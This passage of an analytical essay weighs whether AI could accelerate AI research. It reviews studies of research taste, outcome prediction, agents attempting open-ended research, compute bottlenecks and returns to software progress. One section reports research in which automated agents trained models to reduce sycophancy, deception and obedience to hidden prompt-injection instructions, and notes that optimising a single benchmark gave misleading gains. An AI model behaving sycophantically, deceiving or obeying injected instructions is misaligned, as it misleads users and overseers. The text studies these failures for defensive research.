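The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The human ideas ended with higher scores, but that lead could be due to chance. On every measure except novelty, the lead is statistically significant if each of the 181 reviews counts as separate evidence, but not if each of the 43 projects counts once. Counting by project is safer because the four or five reviews of a project all depend on how that project turned out.

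Reviewers' scores before and after the ideas were carried out were mostly only weakly correlated, and the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting at first tended to be among the less exciting ones afterwards. So the original study measured how good ideas sounded to experts, which was a poor predictor of how well they worked. Human experts, the usual standard for research taste, are therefore not very good at judging ideas before they are tried.

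Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, but newer models seem to have a similar weakness. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from six recent models with the work of human research communities in four fields. The models reached about 26% of the human level at matching the literature a community cites and 18% at matching its ideas. They often proposed the same tasks and methods as human researchers but rarely the same concrete plans.

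An AI proposal that matches no human paper might identify an opportunity that everyone else had missed, but experts gave these proposals the lowest ratings in blind reviews. The AI proposals scored lower than papers from 2026, with the largest gap in expected success and the smallest in presentation. The comparison probably favours people somewhat, because researchers mostly publish ideas that worked. Like the reviewers in 2024, these reviewers judged untested ideas.

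### Predicting which idea will work

A laboratory with 20 ideas and enough chips to test five could gain a lot from knowing which five to try. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can make this kind of prediction, using questions with known answers. Each question describes two methods with the same goal, such as two ways to get a model to break its safety rules, and asks which one performs better on most of a set of benchmarks. The methods and results came from conference papers, and at least one method in each test pair was newer than the main model's training data.

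Models without extra training for the task did badly. GPT-4.1 got about 52% right, even with a tool that found and summarised older papers, and the reasoning models o1 and o3 did about the same or slightly better. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 by training it further on 6,000 earlier pairs, after which it got 77% of the 1,585 test pairs right.

The paper describes the untrained models as no better than random, but they may have had some weak skill that the test partly hid. Each model saw every pair twice, with the order reversed, and had to be right both times. Someone who tossed a coin for each answer would score only 25%.

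Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, but this didn't help, and it scored only 48%. The improvement came from seeing thousands of past outcomes. AI companies have records of many unpublished experiments, including failures, so they might be able to train better predictors than outsiders can.

The comparison with human experts used 45 of the NLP pairs. Five researchers with relevant backgrounds judged each pair, taking about nine minutes per prediction, and their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%). The fine-tuned system was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen after the results were known, raises the human score to 27. With only 45 pairs, the system's true accuracy could plausibly be from about 50% to 78%. The experts might also have done better with more time.

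All 45 pairs came from published papers. Wen and colleagues also tried the system on unpublished ideas from Si and colleagues' project, each paired with a standard method. The system got 21 of 33 right (63.6%), but no experts judged these pairs. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

A predictor could also succeed by using shortcuts instead of understanding the research. Researchers usually report that their own new method wins, so a model might pick whichever method seems newer. The system's accuracy hardly changed when the older method was the better one, or when Wen and colleagues attached the names of famous laboratories to losing ideas. They had a language model suggest other shortcuts and tested 289 of them. For 34, accuracy fell below 62% on the pairs where the shortcut would give the wrong answer. For example, the system tended to pick more complex and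 more specialised methods. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it may rely on other misleading patterns they did not find.

Later work supports the main result. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that smaller fine-tuned models can match or beat the leading general ones at this task, but it did not measure how much such a model would help researchers choose among their own ideas. *rTaste* (2026) lists further tests in which models predict which of two programs will score higher or which training recipe will reach the lowest loss. It also cites evidence that models are strongly biased towards approval when asked whether a proposal is sound. A general-purpose model may therefore approve a proposal that a model trained on real outcomes would have warned against.

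### What failed in open-ended research

Choosing between two finished proposals is easier than running a project in which each result changes what to do next. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested the harder task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), using two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the main question of each paper, six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for chips. An author of each paper graded the result.

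The agents handled all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. Before the study, nine of 11 collaborators had wrongly expected an agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't fix. But both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 on a six-point scale.

In one project, an agent had to design an alarm that goes off when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. The agent was supposed to exploit something particular to that kind of model, and could look at the model's internal signals. It tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such internal signal could detect the drop in accuracy. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, agreed from experience that the signals it had tried don't work, but objected that a few failures cannot rule out every other signal. The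 agent had more than 100 hours left to look for a better approach or run a stronger test.

The other project tested whether structured changes to a language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can control its personality traits. The agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. It picked the traits by hand, without a clear reason. It also measured a trait mainly by counting words typical of it, after training the model on text full of those words, so the score could rise even if the model had only picked up the vocabulary.

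The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, and in 15 rounds the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have redesigned the experiments. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

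Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. This agent used a real dataset in which the data had shifted, which was better than the mostly artificial shifts in the first attempt. But it still ran experiments that were too small, and it spent the full $3,000 in just over two days. The similar result makes it less likely that one model or one set of tools caused the failure.

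Two research questions are a very small sample, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report that they had no answer. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which could have affected how they designed the study and read the logs. They released the reviews, and the detailed logs for the paper that has since become public, so others can check their work.

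Several of these failures matter less when people are in charge. A researcher can keep track of deadlines and budgets, and can refuse to draw a sweeping conclusion from a few small tests. Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early approaches. A non-autonomous model could have supplied those hypotheses and the critical reviews, leaving the researcher to decide when to start again. Kirgis and colleagues did not test this arrangement. It might do considerably better than an agent working alone, but it would still depend on human judgement at the points where the agents failed.

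How much this limits AI progress depends on how much of that progress requires open-ended research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by two of the study's authors, argues that agents can speed up narrow work with a clear measure of success, such as making AI systems more efficient. They doubt that such work alone would lead to explosive progress, and say that nobody yet knows whether open-ended research is essential.

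### Alignment research with a score

Agents built on the same Claude Opus 4.8 did much better when they could rely on benchmarks for part of the judgement. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used these agents to correct ten alignment failures, in which a model behaves against its developers' intentions. The failures included sycophancy (giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees), deception, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

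Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score. Agents could also read each other's results and build on each other's code. The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved, so raising a model from 60% to 80% on a benchmark counted as half. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, combined so that a method scored zero if any benchmark showed no improvement.

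For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The failures counted as "mitigated" improved by very different amounts, with the best method closing 82% of the gap on deception but only about 26% on sycophancy. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to correct all ten failures at once in an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version scored 65% on an alignment test, compared with 72% for the released model. A model helping to train a more capable one is close to the feedback in the objection from research speed, although this work improved the model's behaviour and not its abilities.

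Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

However, each human idea got only one attempt, while the agents' result was the best of about 150. On four of the seven failures, at least one human idea improved the score without noticeably damaging the model's other abilities. The agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea on those four. At 150 methods in 48 hours, that is about 27 attempts, compared with roughly four human ideas per failure. The agents' first ideas therefore don't seem to have been better than the best from a few experienced people. The agents overtook the researchers by trying something, seeing the score and trying again, which the researchers were not allowed to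 do. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison for this reason.

Part of the agents' lead is luck, because the selected methods had the highest of 150 noisy scores, but luck doesn't explain the improvement itself. Chen and colleagues also tested the selected methods with Petri, a tool for provoking bad behaviour in newly invented conversations. Petri had not been used to select the methods, and its tests showed better behaviour for almost every failure. For deception and prompt injection, the hidden-instructions problem, they also tested lower-ranked methods. A method from the middle of the ranking did about as well as the winner on deception and nearly as well on prompt injection.

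Most of the ideas were conventional. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on earlier published work. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference on average, which Chen and colleagues take to suggest that agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. Another explanation is that selecting for high scores leads every search to similar methods. When five agents started from five different human ideas for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods.

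People supplied an important part of the judgement before the search began, by choosing what to measure. Chen and colleagues showed how much this choice matters by letting agents optimise a single benchmark for prompt injection. The best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others meant to measure the same failure, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other. If people had chosen a poor benchmark, 150 attempts would have produced a convincing score but very little real improvement.

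The safeguards also had gaps. The check on the model's general abilities could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points, and instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases. The study comes partly from Anthropic and uses its models as researchers. Chen and colleagues also warn that stronger researchers might have produced better ideas, and that the results may not carry over to research without good benchmarks. In such research, AI-produced work could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, according to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). Advice from a non-autonomous model could mislead a researcher in the same way.

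Withholding agency would not slow this kind of search very much where good benchmarks exist. The agents read papers, wrote code and fixed errors on their own, but 150 attempts is few compared with AlphaEvolve's thousands. If a person spent 15 minutes reading each program before it ran, the search would need about 38 hours of human work, or roughly one working week, for each failure.

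## Research taste and experiment compute as limits on progress

The agents that searched for alignment fixes could try 150 methods per failure because each test took only about half an hour on one chip. Testing a new way to train a leading language model can take far more computing power, and companies don't have chips to spare. One AI researcher interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) said that there was already a backlog of experiments, so a large increase in research labour would not speed up progress enormously.

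The compute objection to rapid self-improvement is that models could generate ideas faster than companies can test them. Researchers usually can't work out by thought alone whether an idea will improve a model, so they have to test it, and tests need chips. If a company can test ten ideas a week, a model that supplies a thousand every evening only adds to the backlog, and an autonomous agent would face the same limit.

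### A formula for labour and compute

How badly scarce chips hold research back depends on how far extra thinking can make up for them. Economists describe trade-offs of this kind with a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output. The usual choice in this debate is the CES function, named for its constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [αC^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of AI progress, C is experiment compute, and L is research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it. All three equal 1 today. The weight α, between 0 and 1, reflects how much compute matters relative to labour. ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is negative, the elasticity is below 1 and the scarcer input limits output.

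In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson works through a case with ρ = −0.2 and equal weights on compute and labour. If compute stays at 1 while labour grows without limit, L^−0.2 shrinks towards zero and Y approaches 0.5^(−5), or 32. Progress could therefore become about 30 times faster, but no faster than that, however many brilliant AI researchers were added.

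The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ. These figures follow from the formula with equal weights and fixed compute:

| Research labour | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 3.2x | 2.8x | 2.4x |
| 100x | 10x | 6.0x | 3.9x |
| 1,000x | 32x | 10x | 4.9x |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 32x | 5.7x |

When ρ = −1, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with 1 − α as the share of work that gets faster. The CES function generalizes this law by letting researchers partly work around the slow input. Raising compute's weight from one half to two thirds would lower the ceiling for ρ = −0.2 from 32x to 7.6x.

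Nobody has a good measurement of ρ for AI research. When Epoch AI made the compute objection, it used an elasticity of 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval's 2014 study of American manufacturing. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which Davidson calculates would cap AI progress at about six times today's pace. Other estimates from the wider economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the cap between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

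Davidson thinks these estimates exaggerate the bottleneck. They come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by thousands or more. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers could become smarter and faster too. The estimates mostly cover short periods, whereas companies given more time find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Fast AI systems might reorganise research in weeks.

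Davidson also argues that chips are the wrong thing to count, because when algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability on the same chips. A sceptic could object that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that better algorithms don't let a company run more of those. Davidson replies that such experiments have become scarcer over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet progress did not slow.

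He also argues against the lower values of ρ because they imply a ceiling below 10x, which he finds implausible after talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour. This argument is less convincing because it mainly restates his view of the ceiling, which is what the two sides disagree about.

Davidson settles on a range of −0.2 to 0 for ρ. He says the exact value makes little difference in the early stages, when labour has grown by no more than a thousandfold. The table already shows a considerable gap at that point, 10x against 32x, although either would be extremely fast.

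### Evidence from AI companies' spending

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour in AI research itself, using the fact that compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should now buy far more compute per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should keep the ratio the same. An elasticity of 2 means that a company uses 2% more compute per employee when pay rises 1% relative to the price of compute.

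They collected figures for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They then estimated the elasticity in two ways:

| Input besides labour | Its price relative to pay | Estimated elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for research | Fell | 2.58 | 0.34 |
| Experiments near the size of the largest models | Rose | −0.10 | 0.18 |

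The first estimate implies that labour and compute replace each other easily, so limited compute would not put a ceiling on research. The second estimate is below zero, which the model does not allow, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra labour would add nothing unless the number of large experiments also grew.

The two results differ because each calculation became cheaper, but the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment near their size became more expensive. Over the same period, pay made up a shrinking share of the companies' costs. If the companies were buying calculations, they shifted their spending towards an input that was getting cheaper, which suggests that it could replace labour. If they were buying large experiments, they spent a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, presumably because they couldn't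 do without it.

Each version has a serious weakness. If the first were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. The second depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute, which Whitfill and Wu could not observe. They used a press report that OpenAI's ratio was one to three in 2024 and applied it to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of large experiments a company can run is constant, and they warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed. The headcounts also include staff who do no research.

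The only direct estimates for AI companies are consistent with both no ceiling on progress and an immediate one. They also treat all labour as equally good. Companies could never have hired people who think 50 times faster, so their past spending can't show what such workers would be worth.

### Five researchers' estimates

The Forethought interviews put the question to people who do the work. In March 2024, five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined that 30 AI copies had replaced each person at their company. Each copy was as skilled as that person and worked 30 times as fast, so research labour rose 900-fold. Compute for experiments kept growing at its recent rate, and the copies ran on additional chips. The researchers then estimated how long a given amount of progress would take:

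| Researcher | Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ten years' progress in four or five years | 2x to 2.5x |
| 2 | Five years' progress in 18 months | 3.3x |
| 3 | Sixty years' progress in three years | 20x |
| 4 | Ten years' progress in three or four years | 2.5x to 3.3x |
| 5 | Ten years' progress in one or two years | 5x to 10x |

The fourth researcher expected a faster start, with the first three years' progress taking less than four months, while the fifth expected a slower start, with three years' progress in one year.

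Most of them said the main constraint was the time and computing power needed for experiments. In the CES formula with equal weights, multiplying labour by 900 produces a 3x gain if ρ is about −0.6, and a 20x gain if ρ is about −0.07. Three of the five were therefore roughly as pessimistic as the economic studies or more so, and one was close to the optimistic end of Davidson's range.

They disagreed even more about how much useful information a company could get from the same chips. The first researcher thought better-designed experiments would make the experimental part of a project 15% faster, and running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible would add 5%. The third estimated a two- to fourfold gain from better design and a tenfold gain from smaller scale. One interviewee argued that many people already choose experiments well and that random variation in the results limits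 how well anybody can choose. Another suspected that a few experiments account for most of the value, in which case a company with abundant good judgement could find more of them.

The interviewers spoke to only five people, whom they found through their own professional networks. Forethought considers their views most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress, which makes their emphasis on compute more striking. The interviews also took place before companies released reasoning models, and the interviewers didn't ask about copies smarter than the staff they replaced.

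### Innovations that pay off only at large scale

Researchers who are short of chips can run small experiments, but these work only if their results hold for large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines how much individual innovations contributed to algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023. It measures each innovation by the compute it saves, so a 2x gain means the same quality for half the compute.

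In one study, researchers removed innovations one at a time from a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the gains were below 2x, and the choice among common learning-rate schedules made almost no difference. The separate gains, including the gain from replacing an older design called the LSTM, multiply to 21.7x, but the measured total was only 7.9x because several of the improvements overlapped.

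The result changed when they trained models of different sizes. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8x to 29x within the range of their experiments, while later refinements to the Transformer gave about the same gain at every size. By extending these trends to the compute that developers used in 2023, they accounted for a total gain of 3,360x. Switching from the LSTM to an early form of the Transformer contributed 352x. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, contributed 3.7x, and everything else they included contributed 2.6x. The switch and the new rule together supplied about ten of the nearly 12 doublings in the total.

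A laboratory that compared the LSTM and the Transformer only at the smallest scale would have seen a useful improvement but missed most of its value. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a shortage of compute makes it harder both to discover important innovations and to benefit from them. Some good ideas might even do worse than existing methods in a small test.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports a similar pattern. On a small version of GPT-2, three innovations that work at any scale together reduced the compute needed by 3.5x. Josephson puts the gain from innovations that need large scale at 10x to 50x or more. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, is a modest example. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on models so small that memory hardly mattered, and its value became clear only as models grew. Conversely,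 many innovations look good in small tests but disappoint in large ones, according to Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 and is cited by Epoch AI.

Davidson points out that progress did not slow as experiments near the largest scale became scarcer. Josephson also has a reply to this: what leading companies now call a small experiment may use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more than researchers had a few years ago, and that may be enough to reveal which ideas work at scale. If so, we can't infer from the last decade what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, because "small" experiments kept growing.

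This evidence has large gaps. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 calculations, so applying their results to the largest models requires extrapolating by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might narrow its gap with the Transformer. They ran no experiments on training data, and their study leaves out reasoning models and the reinforcement learning used to train them.

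Epoch AI suspects that better data explains much of the progress that people credit to algorithms. Developers now filter their data heavily, generate examples for the skills they want, and train small models on the outputs of larger ones. Trained this way, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's abilities for about 3% of the training compute. Progress from better data may depend less on large experiments, and capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute. Non-autonomous models can also contribute to it, because they can write or grade training examples on request.

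Epoch AI wants experiments to replace some of these arguments. It suggests repeating the tests of innovations at larger scales, measuring the gains from later stages of training, and observing how software progress changes when researchers are short of compute. A company could study the effect of a compute shortage by giving similar teams different numbers of chips. Outsiders lack the chips to run such studies easily.

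The two sides' estimates for the most extreme outcome overlap, despite their different arguments. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could produce the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute within a year. The Epoch AI essay, which leans towards the view that compute is a strong bottleneck, puts the chance of a similar jump at around 15%.

### The slow corporations thought experiment

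Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approach the question from the opposite direction, by considering what would happen if a company had less labour. They imagine three companies with the same total compute, equal to ten million of Nvidia's H100 chips running for a year:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
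| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median for a leading AI company | A leading company's usual mix | Equal to the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they get 50 years of working time in one calendar year.

SlowCorp has a huge number of chips but only a week to use them. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of its year or less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar in most respects but adds proportionally more staff, so they expect AutomatedCorp to progress at least ten times faster than NormalCorp, and perhaps 20 times. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would fall far behind but AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why extra labour stops mattering at roughly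 the level companies have today.

The CES formula builds in that kind of asymmetry. With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, cutting labour 250-fold makes research 57 times slower, while raising it 250-fold makes research only 4.4 times faster. The formula places the shift from large losses to small gains at today's mix of labour and compute, because it sets both to 1 and gives them equal weight. That may be a poor description of AI research, where the mix has changed enormously. The compute used to train models grew about ten-million-fold in roughly a decade, while the number of researchers grew far less. If labour was the scarcer input at the start of that period, it could still be so now. But compute may have become abundant first, and companies may have since adapted their research to use it up.

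That adaptation weakens the comparison with SlowCorp. Current methods involve training runs longer than a week, which SlowCorp couldn't finish. A company that had always worked under those conditions would have developed shorter runs spread over more chips, and would lose less. The 10x and 20x figures are also guesses. The thought experiment is a good reason to doubt that the ceiling is very low, but it doesn't measure how high it is.

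It is also of little use for judging models that only advise. AutomatedCorp gets its 50 years of working time because AI does every step. A company whose staff have to carry out the advice themselves gets one year, as NormalCorp does, although its staff would know better how to use it.

### Taste as a multiplier on compute

Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 100 experiments a month, and ten of them produce useful results. If it doubled the number of programmers, it would still run 100 experiments a month, with more waiting to run. If better judgement about what to test made 20 of the experiments useful, progress would double with the same chips and staff.

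In this example, taste multiplies what each unit of compute produces rather than replacing compute, so progress is roughly the number of experiments times their average value. The CES ceiling limits how many experiments extra labour can deliver, but not how valuable they are.

More programmers would help somewhat in practice. They could make experiments run more efficiently, and the Forethought interviewees said that a lack of code, not chips, usually holds up small experiments. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, models the effect by treating code and all other research work as separate inputs. In the simplest version (ρ = 0), code's weight is the share of time researchers spend coding. Coding took 40 days of the earlier 100-day project, so doubling the amount of code would multiply research output by 2^0.4, or about 1.3, if there were enough chips to run the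 extra code.

The multiplier from taste may be large. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) separates taste from the number of experiments in the same way, and by default gives a researcher at the 99.9th percentile 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. Davidson cites a survey, covering more than taste, in which eight AI researchers' median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. Both figures are judgements and cover only the range of human ability.

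Choosing experiments better can speed up progress only so much. If ten in 100 experiments are useful, perfect selection could raise progress at most tenfold. To go further, researchers would need experiments more informative than today's useful ones. That is plausible if a few experiments produce most of the value, but unlikely if random variation hides most of what researchers could learn from an experiment.

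Researchers develop taste by trying many ideas and seeing which ones tend to work, so the compute shortage that limits experiments also limits how fast taste can improve. Thinking for longer helps up to a point, after which only new results can show which line of reasoning was right. Skill from one area may also not carry over to another. For example, thousands of small tests of LSTMs would have taught a researcher little about how Transformers behave at a scale nobody had tried.

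A model can learn from experiments that have already been run. No person could study every result in a large company's records, and GPT-4.1 became much better at predicting which of two methods would win after training on 6,000 past comparisons. Similar training could suddenly improve a company's research taste without any new experiments. Once a model has learned from the existing records, further improvement would depend on how quickly new results arrive and how much it learns from each. Better taste makes each new experiment more informative, which could improve taste again, but each round would still have to wait for experiments to run on the available chips.

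### What each view implies for a model that only advises

Agency matters less to the pace of research when compute is a strong bottleneck. Suppose that people using a non-autonomous model do ten times as much research work as before, while agents would do 1,000 times as much. With a strong bottleneck (ρ = −0.4), progress would be 2.4 times faster with the non-autonomous model and 4.9 times faster with agents, so withholding agency would roughly halve the pace. With a weaker bottleneck (ρ = 0), the figures are 3.2 and 32, a tenfold difference. A rule against agents would therefore slow research a great deal if compute hardly limits it, but if compute limits it tightly, the speed-up would be modest with or without the rule.

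The size of the experiments matters for the same reason. If the most valuable innovations can be identified only through large experiments, a company will run few of these and wait days or weeks for each, so the minutes or hours a person takes to start one would make little difference. Research that relies on thousands of small, quick tests would lose much more time to human delays.

A rule against agents does least to prevent the speed-up that comes from research taste, because people can act on good advice within minutes. The models tested so far have shown only parts of this skill, mostly after training on past results or with a benchmark to guide them.

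## When faster research becomes self-sustaining

Better judgement or more research labour may raise the pace of AI progress only once. The pace will keep rising only if each improvement in AI software (everything except the chips, including algorithms, training data and prompting) raises research productivity by more than it raises the difficulty of finding the next improvement. A measured doubling of the pace would not show that this condition holds, because the doubling could be a one-time gain.

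### Two outcomes in a toy model

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a toy model in which AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips do all the research. Each system writes one paper a month. After enough papers, the software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many systems. The two cases below differ only in how many papers each doubling takes.

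| Doubling | Systems at work | Papers needed (fizzle) | Months | Papers needed (explosion) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

In the fizzle, the number of papers needed triples each time the workforce doubles, so progress slows even though AI keeps improving AI. In the explosion, the number needed grows by half each time, and the arithmetic gives unlimited progress after eight months, though real software would reach physical limits first.

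Human population growth followed the accelerating pattern for a long time. The population took about 1,100 years to double from about 200 million, but 60 years to double from 1.6 billion (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*). A larger population had more farmers and also more people inventing better ways to farm.

### The returns parameter r

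The parameter r is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is 1, each doubling of software takes twice as much research as the last, so a workforce that doubles each time the software does will finish every doubling in the same time. In the table, r is about 0.6 for the fizzle and about 1.7 for the explosion.

When AI does all the research, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. If the first took a month, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress would be slowing, but software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year. With r = 3, each doubling takes 37% less time than the last, and the fifth would take under five days.

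Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, derive r from a standard model of economic growth:

dS/dt = k × R^λ × S^(1−β), where R = L^α × C^(1−α)

S is the level of software, dS/dt is how fast it improves, and k is a constant. R is research input, which combines cognitive labour L with experiment compute C. The exponents represent three separate effects:

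- β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.
- λ is below 1 when researchers working at the same time get in each other's way or duplicate work.
- α is the weight of labour in research (in the earlier CES formula, α was the weight of compute).

If compute is fixed and AI does all the cognitive work, L rises in proportion to S, and r equals λα/β. For example, λ = 0.8, α = 0.6 and β = 0.4 give r = 1.2. This model assumes that labour can make up for scarce compute without limit, which is the optimistic case in the debate over compute.

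### How large r is

Nobody can yet observe research done entirely by AI, so Eth and Davidson use historical data to compare how fast software became more efficient with how fast the human research effort behind it grew. Most of the estimates they use come from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (plausible range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed for training) | 1.6 |
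| Solvers for logic puzzles known as Boolean satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a common method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

They trust the image recognition figure most, because that field is closest to today's leading AI systems. The last figure is the roughest and comes from dividing a 28% yearly improvement in the typical algorithm by 7% yearly growth in the number of programmers.

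These estimates leave out some kinds of progress. They mostly measure doing the same task with less computing, while much of the value of recent AI comes from tasks that earlier models couldn't do at all. Eth and Davidson think that counting new capabilities might double r, and that counting improvements made after the main training run might double it again, so their best guess for r is 1 to 4. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains came while researchers were getting more chips, and some of those gains may have been easy discoveries that only became available at each new scale of computing.

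The data therefore don't settle whether r is above 1. The range for the image recognition estimate includes values above and below 1, and the estimate is based on the number of researchers, ignoring any change in how good they were. The later adjustments are judgements, and they are at least as large as the gap between the central estimate and 1.

Davidson and Houlden later settled on a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and gave a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after full automation. That percentage follows almost directly from the range, because they spread probability evenly across it on a logarithmic scale, which puts 58% above 1. Lowering both ends of the range by a fifth would reduce that share to about 48%.

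A value of 1.2 would also produce only mild acceleration. Each doubling would take 11% less time than the last, so software would have to improve 64-fold before the doubling time halved, and duplicated work would slow this further. Much of the speedup in Davidson and Houlden's forecast comes from the initial jump when AI takes over the research, which they expect to make software progress about eight times faster (with a range from two to 32). They give a 60% chance that software improvements alone would then produce more than three years of overall AI progress in one year, and a 20% chance of more than ten years.

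### The condition with people in the loop

Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses the research to understand it or check it for safety. That assumption fails for non-autonomous AI because people still do part of the work. The following illustrative derivation extends their model to that case, but no study has measured its main quantity.

Suppose that AI contributes a share a of the cognitive labour and people contribute the rest, in the same multiplicative (Cobb-Douglas) form that the model uses for labour and compute:

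L = H^(1−a) × S^a

H is human labour, which stays fixed for now. Doubling the software no longer doubles cognitive labour but multiplies it by 2^a. With a = 0.5, that is only 1.41. Putting this into the growth law gives a growth rate proportional to S^(λαa − β). The rate rises as software improves only if λαa is greater than β, which is the same as:

a × r > 1

With r = 1.2, a must exceed about 0.83. In the earlier 100-day project, the model helped with tasks that used to take 70 of the 100 days. If time is a fair measure of how much each task matters, a is 0.7 and a × r is 0.84, so progress would gradually slow after its initial jump.

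Since r is so uncertain, the likelihood of acceleration at different values of a is more informative. The last column below uses Davidson and Houlden's range for r.

| AI's share of cognitive labour (a) | r must exceed | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 58% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 54% |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 4% |

On these assumptions, self-sustaining acceleration is less likely if people still do 30% of the thinking, but it remains a real possibility. It becomes clearly unlikely only if people do at least half.

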